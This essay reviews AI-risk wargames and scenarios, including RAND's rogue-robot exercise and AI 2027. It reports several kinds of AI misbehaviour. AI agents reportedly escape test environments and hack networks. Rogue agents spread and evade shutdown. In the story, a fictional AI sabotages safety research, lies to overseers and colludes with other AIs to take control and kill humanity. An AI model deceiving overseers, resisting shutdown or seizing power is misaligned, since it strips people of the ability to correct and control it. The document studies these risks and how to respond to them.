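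A rogue AI agent could exploit the same machines, since a flaw in a Chinese-made robot would be as useful to anyone else who found it as to China. But if such robots began to attack people in Los Angeles, many officials would take this as evidence against China. Even some of Waymo's newer vehicles are vans from the Chinese brand Zeekr, fitted with Waymo's own computers and sensors. Investigators would have to identify the attacker without relying on where the vehicles were made, while reporters and members of Congress asked why the cars were Chinese.

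The government would also need the manufacturers' help. Smith and colleagues note that many of the affected machines may come from abroad, so any plan to shut them down has to include foreign companies. Nearly all the foreign companies that make humanoids are Chinese, so China, the country players were most likely to suspect, also has the best technical knowledge of how to stop the robots. This makes the choice between confronting China and working with it even harder than in RAND's sessions, whose published plot does not specify who made the machines.

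### Whether AI agents can break in by themselves

This premise requires much less imagination now than it did when RAND ran the exercise in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

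The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. But the network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. A thousand attempts on similar networks would cost less than a house in Los Angeles. Attacking many different organisations at once no longer requires a large team of skilled people, so the variety of machines in the first turn is a much weaker objection.

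The tests show what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. For the scenario to happen, an agent would also have to start or continue an attack that nobody wanted. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Loss of control has therefore already happened on a small scale, so a player in late 2026 would have less reason to dismiss the scenario than one in spring 2025.

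### Whether the agents could survive and spread

In the second turn, the agents have evaded a worldwide search by governments and companies for a week and have continued to spread. This is much harder than leaving a test environment, and none of the evidence above shows that an AI system could do it.

A leading AI model needs too much computing power to run on a vacuum cleaner, and probably too much to run on a car. The agents would have to run mainly in data centres, on expensive chips whose owners monitor them, and send instructions to machines elsewhere. If enough owners noticed and disconnected the right computers, the machines would stop receiving instructions. The players who suggested isolating compromised data centres had identified a real weakness.

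On the other hand, Smith and colleagues point out that the US government has little ability to see what an AI agent is doing on private networks. It would depend on the networks' owners or operators to notice the problem and report it. Thousands of companies would be examining their own systems, some of them badly, and an agent that lost one data centre could continue in another. Smaller models are also becoming more capable, so a useful agent could run on more computers. For these reasons, an agent could conceivably survive for a week. It is a much stronger assumption that the agent could control "global digital systems" within the same week, and RAND offers no argument that this could happen so quickly.

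This assumption had a large effect on the results. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent, and Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. The designers had chosen the extent of that spread before the exercise began. If the agents had reached only three companies by the second briefing, players would probably have spent the hour on how to contain them. The players' pessimism is a reason to catch such an agent early, but it isn't evidence about whether governments would do so.

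### Whether general-purpose AI could run the robots

Vermeer and colleagues' worst case is a physically capable robot with an AGI inside it. They accept that experts disagree about when AGI will exist, and that many problems must be solved before general-purpose AI models for robots become practical. But they think a generally capable robot is plausible in the near future.

The exercise depends on this less than their paper does, because an attacker who gains access to a machine with one well-developed skill can use that skill. A driverless car, for example, already has software that can drive, so an agent that gained control of it would not have to install an AGI in it. A water plant likewise already has equipment for moving water.

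Humanoids are different because their skills are still poor. The International Federation of Robotics finds that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. If a manufacturer's own engineers can't get a humanoid to do useful work without a remote operator, an intruder probably can't get it to do much either. A highly capable AI agent might replace the remote operator, but companies would have strong reasons to use that ability first, so useful humanoids would become common before dangerous ones.

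This limits what the agents could do with the factories they seize in the second turn. They could stop a factory or ruin its products just by controlling its equipment, but keeping it running still takes people to replace worn parts, receive deliveries and clear jams. Written scenarios of human extinction often require machines that can do all of this work, whereas RAND's players only had to face an attacker that could cause damage.

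Vermeer and colleagues suggest several restrictions to reduce this danger. Governments could prohibit AGI in the systems that control mobile robots and require narrower AI trained for navigation and the robot's particular task. They could also forbid an AGI from writing or downloading control software for a robot without a person's approval. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest giving a robot only the features its job requires, so one that never needs to pick anything up wouldn't have hands.

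Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and that a rule limiting them would hold back the American robot industry while competitors carried on. The rule would also be hard to enforce. A malicious manufacturer would ignore it, an honest one might find a design that complied with its wording but still defeated its purpose, and inspectors would have millions of machines to check. They conclude that there are few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on robots' capabilities that a government would be sure not to regret.

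### Whether anyone could switch the machines off

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that might be compromised, but doubted that the US government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they questioned whether a large coordinated shutdown was possible. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an attacker who controls a machine's software may also control a software switch.

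Neither RAND publication shows that today's machines lack a reliable stop. Factory robots ordinarily have emergency stop buttons, and a worker can cut the power to most of them. Humanoids and drones stop when their batteries run out, unless somebody recharges them. Driverless cars also have to return to a depot. A robot attack would therefore weaken within hours or days if people refused to service the machines, even if the software behind it survived. That would have been little help to the 26 people in Los Angeles, but it is a good reason to doubt that an insurgency would last long.

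A stopped machine can also be dangerous. Accounts of the Wuhan outage differ on whether the cars' safety measures activated. Caixin Global reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars activated no emergency protocol and did not pull over, and that some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The accounts could both be accurate if stopping in the lane was the safety measure. That would be reasonable for one malfunctioning car on a quiet street but a poor response for 100 cars on elevated roads.

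A deliberate shutdown in the United States could have similar effects. Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the president ordered every car to stop at once, many passengers would be stranded and some cars would block ambulances. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, so many of the stopped cars would have nobody inside to press a button or call for help.

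Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should, in order of priority, avoid people, avoid critical infrastructure, and go to a safe place to wait for repair. They would also give authorised human controllers an encrypted wireless link to each robot so they could steer it away from danger. Robots would receive software updates only while parked and wired to an approved charging station. This would make it harder to spread one malicious update to a whole fleet, but every robot would have to return to a station to receive an urgent fix.

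The wireless link is the hardest of these proposals to judge. It would have given RAND's players the control they wanted in the first turn. But in the second turn the agents have penetrated networks worldwide, and the computers that send the authorised commands would be among the most valuable targets. An attacker who captured them could use the link that the law required manufacturers to install to stop or steer every car in a city.

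## Written scenarios of human extinction

Unlike the agents in Robot Insurgency, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and replace its chips, so a scenario of human extinction has to explain how the AI keeps running without them. *AI 2027* (April 2025) and RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) both try to explain this. Neither has players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the RAND study a wargame.

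The RAND study and *AI 2027* use almost opposite methods. RAND's researchers started from the claim that AI cannot threaten humanity with extinction and looked for a scenario that would refute it. *AI 2027* extends current trends into a single story with two endings, one of which is extinction.

### RAND's search for a counterexample

RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They also took "extinction" literally. Killing 99.99% of eight billion people would not count, because 800,000 would survive.

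The researchers considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale). They found nuclear weapons insufficient. Vermeer, who also wrote *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American, argues that people are too numerous and too spread out for the world's warheads to kill them all, even if an AI could launch every one and a nuclear winter followed. For pathogens, the researchers concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause, but they could not rule it out.

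Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and an AI that secretly organised their production on a huge scale might make the whole planet uninhabitable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that climate change is an unlikely route to extinction, which is true of ordinary warming but omits the engineered warming that troubled the researchers most.

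They could neither show that AI definitely poses an extinction threat nor rule it out. The word "conclusively" makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario that only might work is not enough to refute it. But failing to find a conclusive case among three known threats doesn't prove that none exists, because an AI could combine several methods or invent another. Even a perfect counterexample would show only that extinction is possible, not how likely it is.

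### What an AI would need

The more useful result for policymakers is probably the list of four things an AI would need in any of the three cases. It would need the objective of causing extinction and control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to operate without human maintenance, because some people would survive the initial disaster and the AI would have to keep going until they were dead too.

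This makes extinction by accident very unlikely, though an accident could still kill an enormous number of people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of what AI still lacks, including long-term planning, access to real-world systems and the ability to resist shutdown. AI agents recently escaped test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that some of these gaps are narrowing. But every data centre still depends on human maintenance, and there has been no comparable progress in reducing that dependence.

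RAND's researchers did not try to explain how an AI would acquire all four. *AI 2027* tries to explain this, and describes the killing itself in only a few sentences.

### How *AI 2027* reaches extinction

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. By early 2027, its models have almost completely automated programming, and China steals one of them. Each model helps build a better one, leading by December 2027 to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

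For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 it assumes that AI accelerates its own development, which it warns is much harder to predict. It allows for progress in 2027 to be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

The next assumption is that the AI develops goals its developers didn't intend. OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks and to be honest and harmless, but the first kind of training gradually overrides the second. Agent-4's goals become continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down, with no concern for people. It sabotages research that might expose it. The company's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep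 using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from the company. Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains why in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would soon fall behind the ones still inside. If it spread through other people's computers, somebody would probably notice and governments would unite against it. An AI that stays has the company's chips, and officials eventually ask for its advice.

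Lifland's argument seriously challenges the premise of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue agents spread through the world's networks in a week. If he is right, a capable and patient AI would avoid the kind of attack in RAND's exercise. He allows an exception for an AI that expects its developer to replace it and cannot influence its replacement, since it may have little to lose by escaping.

In 2028, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. The scenario deliberately gives it no power to hypnotise people. It uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, but is better at them than anyone else. It persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. That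 is far more than today's output of humanoid robots, though the robots in the story come in many forms.

In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one that is supposed to serve everybody, but the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, as robots and solar panels run out of room, the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. The robot economy then expands through the solar system.

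All four of RAND's requirements are met by then, though the first is met unexpectedly. The AI kills people because they are in its way, without ever setting out to make humanity extinct, so a government looking for an AI that hates humans would be looking for the wrong thing.

### The robot economy and the last step

In the story, two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the killing because the AI must first be able to survive without people. Agent-5 could plausibly have attempted a coup much earlier, but Lifland says the AI is in no hurry and wants to be extremely confident that its robots can manage alone. He adds that the writers did not think much about the exact timing.

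This requires a very fast industrial expansion. The human economy takes roughly 20 years to double, and *AI 2027* assumes that a robot economy could double in about one. It notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. However, a car factory doesn't produce another car factory. A self-sufficient robot economy would also have to make its own machine tools, power equipment and advanced chips, and whichever of these was slowest to produce would limit the rest. *AI 2027* argues that superintelligent managers would redesign the whole process, which nobody can test today.

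Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, would kill all humans at less than 50%. He says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. An AI with an entire solar system to exploit could keep people alive with a small share of its resources, and it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. A reader could therefore accept everything in the scenario up to 2029 and still expect humanity to survive, though with no control over its future.

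### The ending in which humans keep control

*AI 2027* has another ending that branches off at the committee's vote. In this one, two members change their votes and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in dozens of outside experts. They question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then builds a series of more transparent models, ending with a superintelligence that does what its developers intended.

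The slowdown delays superintelligence until April 2028, only four months later than in the other ending. China's AI is still misaligned, and the American AI gets its cooperation in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The small committee that oversees OpenBrain controls the most powerful technology in history, and the ending leaves open whether the committee gives up that power.

They consider this ending less likely than the other and say it makes optimistic technical assumptions. Lifland says they tried to write a version in which solving the problem took longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented".

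*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this scenario as a recommendation, but consider it plausible enough to aim for.

### How the dates have moved

The writers considered 2027, the year in the title, the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which each of them thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians were later because the remaining probability was spread over many later years.

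Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved several times after publication. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the earlier changes, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April 2026 change.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
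| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than in January |

Newspapers reported the delay in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the writers now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project objected that press reports of the change contained substantial errors. A comparison with 2027 exaggerates the delay, because the group's median forecast had never been 2027.

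By November the forecasts had moved much closer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

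The writers deserve credit for publishing these changes and responding to evidence. But even under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the acceleration implied by METR's figures had less than a 4% chance of happening. A government planning around the January forecast would have thought it had years longer than one planning around the November forecast.

### What the critics dispute

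Much of the early criticism was about the model used to forecast the dates. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued that one of its curves rose so steeply that it reached infinity within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were good and that the team had changed the model in response, but he rejected titotal's broader view that this kind of exercise has little value.

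The debate has since shifted to whether faster AI research leads to superintelligence. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues against the idea that AI will improve itself ever faster. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepts METR's findings but argues that they concern only AI research. An AI that is excellent at improving AI might still need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in them, and collecting it could take a long time. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

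Tadepalli's objection matters a great deal for the extinction ending, where the AI has to lobby politicians and run factories as well as write code. Lifland's own forecasts are compatible with it. His median estimate of the time from automated programming to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. Others have become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, but also that many people are sceptical.

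Lifland himself pointed out another weakness. The story has a single company far ahead of its American rivals, because OpenAI seemed to be when the writers began in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but they kept the old assumption because changing it would have meant rewriting much of what followed. With several equally capable companies, other AIs could help watch for a rogue one, and no single AI would automatically become the government's adviser. But if all of them were misaligned, they might cooperate, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the story.

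### Why a detailed story feels likely

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, since one more thing has to happen. But details can make the story feel more likely, because they supply causes. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the possible causes of a break.

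The same thing can happen to a reader of *AI 2027*. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to each of four claims, assuming the earlier ones are true: superintelligence arrives around the end of the decade, its goals conflict with ours, the people in charge press ahead despite the warnings, and the AI gains control of industry and the armed forces. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If she then gives a 50% chance that the AI kills everyone, the chance of this ending is about 20%, so she should expect it not to happen even though she found every step but the last very likely.

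Specific details lower the figure much further. Lifland recalls giving Agent-4's goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding them as another step, at 15%, lowers the total to about 3%. But that is the probability of this version of the story, and an AI with different goals might also cause human extinction. Quoting 3% as the risk of extinction would be the opposite of the mistake forecasters made in 1983.

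Long lists of steps can also make a real danger look negligible. Twenty steps at 90% each have a combined probability of only 12% if they are independent, but once the first few happen, the rest may become almost certain. The story's AI controls nearly everything by 2029, so it would be wrong to treat each later victory as an independent event.

A story made up only of likely events would also be unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years, but a writer who always chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include it. The writers therefore included some surprises, knowing that each was unlikely and that critics would single them out.

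### What the detail is good for

The best defence of such detail is that it gives critics specific claims to dispute. It is hard to argue with someone who says only that a superintelligence would find a way to kill us. *AI 2027* describes a specific route, so Tadepalli can dispute the jump from AI research to everything else, and an engineer can dispute how fast factories could multiply. Its writers also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland says that few were as good as he had hoped.

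Dates and numbers also let readers check the story as time passes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, by its main measure, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%, but acknowledged some clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies into a single national project, as it does in the story by mid-2026, and a survey of how much the public cared about AI showed no progress. It helps that the writers published these failures themselves, although outside graders would be more convincing.

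So far, however, the grades cover only the part of the story that relied most on measured trends. The ending depends on what goals an AI would have and how it would act once nobody could stop it. The writers compare predicting this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Getting the pace of 2026 roughly right is so far only weak evidence that they are right about 2030.

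## How government responses are tested

*AI 2027* specifies whether its response works, but players in a tabletop exercise can't decide whether theirs does, and they usually never find out. How much others can learn from the players' choice depends on how the organisers prompted it. Organisers may give players a list of options, ask them to rate proposed policies, record what they say the government lacks, or ask them afterwards what would have prevented the crisis. A few exercises also test the players' plan against an opponent or a change in the crisis that the plan didn't allow for.

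### Choosing options and looking back

Players in RAND's exercises discuss courses of action that the designers have written and presented as the work of the players' fictional staffs. Players who reject an option have to explain why, which helps show what a decision depends on. In Robot Insurgency, players often rejected an option because it made sense only if a particular country or group had carried out the attack. The format is poorly suited to finding options that the designers left out, and a vague option can attract support that it would lose once somebody filled in the details.

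Shutting down vulnerable machines and infrastructure was one such option. Smith and colleagues report that players were unsure which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list has 16 sectors, including energy, water, food and finance, so it covers much of the economy and doesn't indicate which systems to shut down first.

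In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, players who worked backward from the crisis to consider earlier preparations discussed building shutdown switches into networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and questioned whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. The government had seemed to badly need a switch during the crisis, but players now had to imagine living for years with one that officials, or a hacker who found it, could use to turn off other people's machines.

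Looking back has its own bias, though, because players know exactly which disaster is coming, so almost any measure against it seems worth the money. A real government has to divide its budget among many possible disasters, most of which will never happen.

### How NTI's players rated six policies

In the last move of NTI's 2025 exercise, players rated six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. Severance and colleagues describe the ratings in words, without vote counts.

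| Option | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access to powerful tools | Medium to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly |
| Incentives, such as conditions on grants | Best within one country | No clear rating | Low |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high | Medium | No clear rating |
| Codes of conduct | Doubtful | High | No clear rating |
| Punitive measures | Disputed | Doubtful internationally | No clear rating |
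| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | Potentially high |

Players favoured managed access, in which users have to show who they are and what they want the tool for. Simple registration would be enough for a low-risk tool, but for a dangerous one the provider would check the user's institution, scientific credentials and project documents. Players knew that academics like to publish their tools openly, but thought a managed service could keep much of what academics value about openness, such as easy access and the chance for others to validate a tool. They also wanted researchers from every region to have access, and scientists to have a say in the rules.

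The exercise's attacker, KILL-9, could have been used to test managed access, but the published discussion doesn't mention anyone doing so. With its virologists and fake start-up, KILL-9 could apply for access with real credentials and a plausible company. A careful reviewer might still reject the application, which would leave a record for investigators. But most existing design tools are already free to download, so managed access would mainly protect future ones. The "medium to high" rating may be right for a less organised attacker, but it is hard to defend for KILL-9.

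The low rating for data controls has a different problem, because the players mainly objected to a policy that NTI hadn't proposed. NTI had defined the option as covering only data that is not yet public or does not yet exist. The players rejected it largely because so much biological data is already in public databases, and Severance and colleagues note that there was little discussion of private or future data. The players may still have been right to dislike the option, since scientists depend on sharing large datasets.

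Opinions on the rest were mixed. Players liked the idea of funding agencies requiring grant applicants to follow biosecurity rules. Most saw value in screening, in which a tool checks its own output for dangerous designs, but one player said today's screening tools "aren't very good". Several worried that codes of conduct would amount to "security theater", a visible precaution that stops nobody.

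The report's recommendations come from its authors, who say that the players do not necessarily share them. The report asks governments and donors to fund research on managed access and screening, to set up AI safety institutes that also cover biology, and to support an international platform for good practice, such as the forum that NTI itself founded. It therefore recommends research on the players' favourite policy rather than a rule requiring it. That seems appropriate, because support for the policy came from one conversation among 14 people.

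### What players wished they had

RAND's reports rely more on what players said they wanted than on ratings. Players in Viral Uplift ranked better disease surveillance and early warning first, but they didn't have to give anything up to ask for them. The ranking would be more convincing if each group had received a fixed budget to divide among surveillance, intelligence work and vaccine factories.

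The list from Robot Insurgency is longer, and Smith and colleagues report how often most of the items came up.

| What players wanted | Runs, out of four | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines | 4 | Which machines, and who would give the order |
| Fast analysis and attribution of AI attacks | 4 | Whether officials or AI companies would do the work |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 | How to keep the agents out of the backups |
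| A back channel to China about rogue AI | 4 | Whether it would survive a military standoff |
| A way to attack the rogue AI | 4 | Whether anything would work |
| Plans for public messaging | 2 | What to ask civilians to do |
| Secure communications | 1 | How many organisations could use them |

The number of groups that asked for something is a bad guide to its importance. Secure communications came up in only one run, when players realised that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and data networks. Yet almost everything else on the list depends on secure communications, because companies can't coordinate a shutdown, and Washington can't consult Beijing, over lines the attacker may control. The other three groups apparently didn't notice this, which is a reason to run a scenario several times.

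Players can also agree that a plan is needed but disagree about what it should contain. They all thought the government would need good messaging, but they split over whether it should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Officials can't write that message until someone settles the disagreement, so a list that includes "public messaging strategies" makes the problem look closer to solved than it was.

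The players' no-regret responses have a similar weakness. They included better cyberdefences, plans to neutralise dangerous robots, and the isolation of suspect data centres. A government is unlikely to regret better defences or written plans. Isolating a data centre is riskier, even if it makes sense whoever is responsible, because choosing the wrong one may needlessly cut off a hospital or a bank.

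Analysts can also look for such measures without players. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes 20 policy options after considering five directions AI could take, from a plateau in progress to systems that automate their own improvement. That is a broader test than the one RAND's players applied, since they compared possible culprits within a single crisis. But a paper study has no players to point out practical problems, such as a plan's reliance on working telephones.

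### Striking back at a rogue AI

The players in Robot Insurgency who wanted to attack the rogue AI agents weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. A month after the report on the exercise, RAND published a study that examined the most extreme options more closely than the players could.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and on a global scale: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

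He found none of them reliable. Nobody knows how much computing equipment the explosions would disable, particularly inside solid buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and a partial one would still cut people off from essential services. A hunter AI is speculative and might itself escape control.

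Vermeer also points out that an attack of this kind has to hurt the AI more than it hurts people. The attack would destroy the electricity, computers and communications that people would need to fight whatever survived. An AI with protected equipment and stored copies of itself might recover first.

He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be an important part of any overall strategy. So the study rules out the most desperate ideas on the players' list without showing that the milder ones would work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building some of the milder ones, in the form of emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

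Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one from getting this far. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends some preventive steps, including better protection for the files that make up a trained model.

### Exercises with serving officials

Officials are useful in an exercise because they know, as analysts cannot, which of their powers work in practice. RAND Europe ran sessions for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila as partners. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 to 20 senior officials in each session, all playing members of a national cabinet. In the story,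 criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The players' government has funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so any action against the company means admitting a mistake.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety constraints and that anyone can download. This tests responses that rely on restricting a single model. If a minister planned to make FlowGPT's developer restrict its model, the criminals can now switch to the other one, but a plan to strengthen the power grid's defences is still useful. The designers wrote this turn in advance. Designers can build in a test like this without umpires or an opponent, as long as they know which assumption they want to test.

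The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding to them, so they wanted their governments to agree beforehand on thresholds for declaring one. They also had no basic review of how exposed their infrastructure was, and had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

Players in three of RAND's scenarios wanted independent technical expertise. Those in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyse AI models quickly, and Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that emerged from Two Moonshots, in which an American company claims to have reached AGI. RAND's designers built each of the three crises around a technical question that the government couldn't answer by itself, so players were always likely to ask for someone who could. That makes it less telling that people facing three different crises asked for the same thing.

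In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies worked through a simulated attack on an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The agency kept the details of the attack secret. An official said the session helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call at each other's organizations. This result was small, but participants could use it immediately.

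### An exercise with an opponent

The July 2026 session for members of Congress was unusual because the players faced an opponent. CSIS, the think tank that ran it, had built an AI agent called Red Kraken to play Beijing and trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

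The lawmakers spread their defences widely in the first move. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the next move, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, so Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with commercial services they had left exposed. By the third move, it had turned to undefended logistics software. This format comes much closer than RAND's to testing a response, because players had to deal with the consequences of each choice.

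However, the rules decided much of the outcome. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defenders put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who sees or guesses this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. Moving the defenders' tokens only changes which targets fall. Red Kraken responded to the lawmakers' choices each time, so it was almost certain to find targets it could win whatever they did. The exercise showed lawmakers how hard it is to defend many targets at once, but not whether China would start with the ports.

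CSIS also says the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. It cites real precedents for some of the agent's moves, but the resemblance is unsurprising because CSIS trained the agent on past Chinese operations. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check whether Beijing would make the same choices in a crisis over Taiwan.

The organisers and at least one player drew different lessons from the session. CSIS recommended that Congress fund more games with AI opponents, renew the law under which companies share information about cyber threats, and extend cybersecurity grants to states and cities. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the lawmakers' side, was also interested in AI opponents. But in comments reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he emphasised including cyber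 weapons in military sales to other countries, and said that Taiwan was badly prepared. Reporters had to leave before play began, as DiMolfetta notes, so outsiders can't tell which lessons came from the game and which the participants already believed.

### A full-scale comparison

Government exercises can be much larger. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, which was not about AI, simulated a pandemic in three stages between September and November 2025, covering the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. Ministers, government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local emergency planners took part.

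An exercise of this size can reveal failures that 14 people around a table would miss. In a tabletop exercise, players can say "we distribute the masks" and the masks count as distributed. In a national exercise, a department has to send an instruction and a local planner has to receive it, and they may discover that each thought the other had the lorries. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on US government cybersecurity, argues more generally that agencies need realistic exercises, not just checklists and written plans, to expose what they have overlooked.

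A government can't repeat an exercise as large as Pegasus every month with a different assumption, and an exercise of that size needs existing plans to rehearse. For a disease outbreak, Britain has stockpiles, and its laboratories and public health service can practise their jobs. According to RAND's players, the United States had neither a plan nor the means to find machines that a rogue AI had compromised and shut them down. A small discussion was probably the right format for that problem in 2025, since it could show that the plan was missing for much less money than a national exercise.

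### From a wish to a plan

A response plan has to identify the event that triggers it, the person who decides and the action that follows. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread would be the warning sign. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and did not brief the president.

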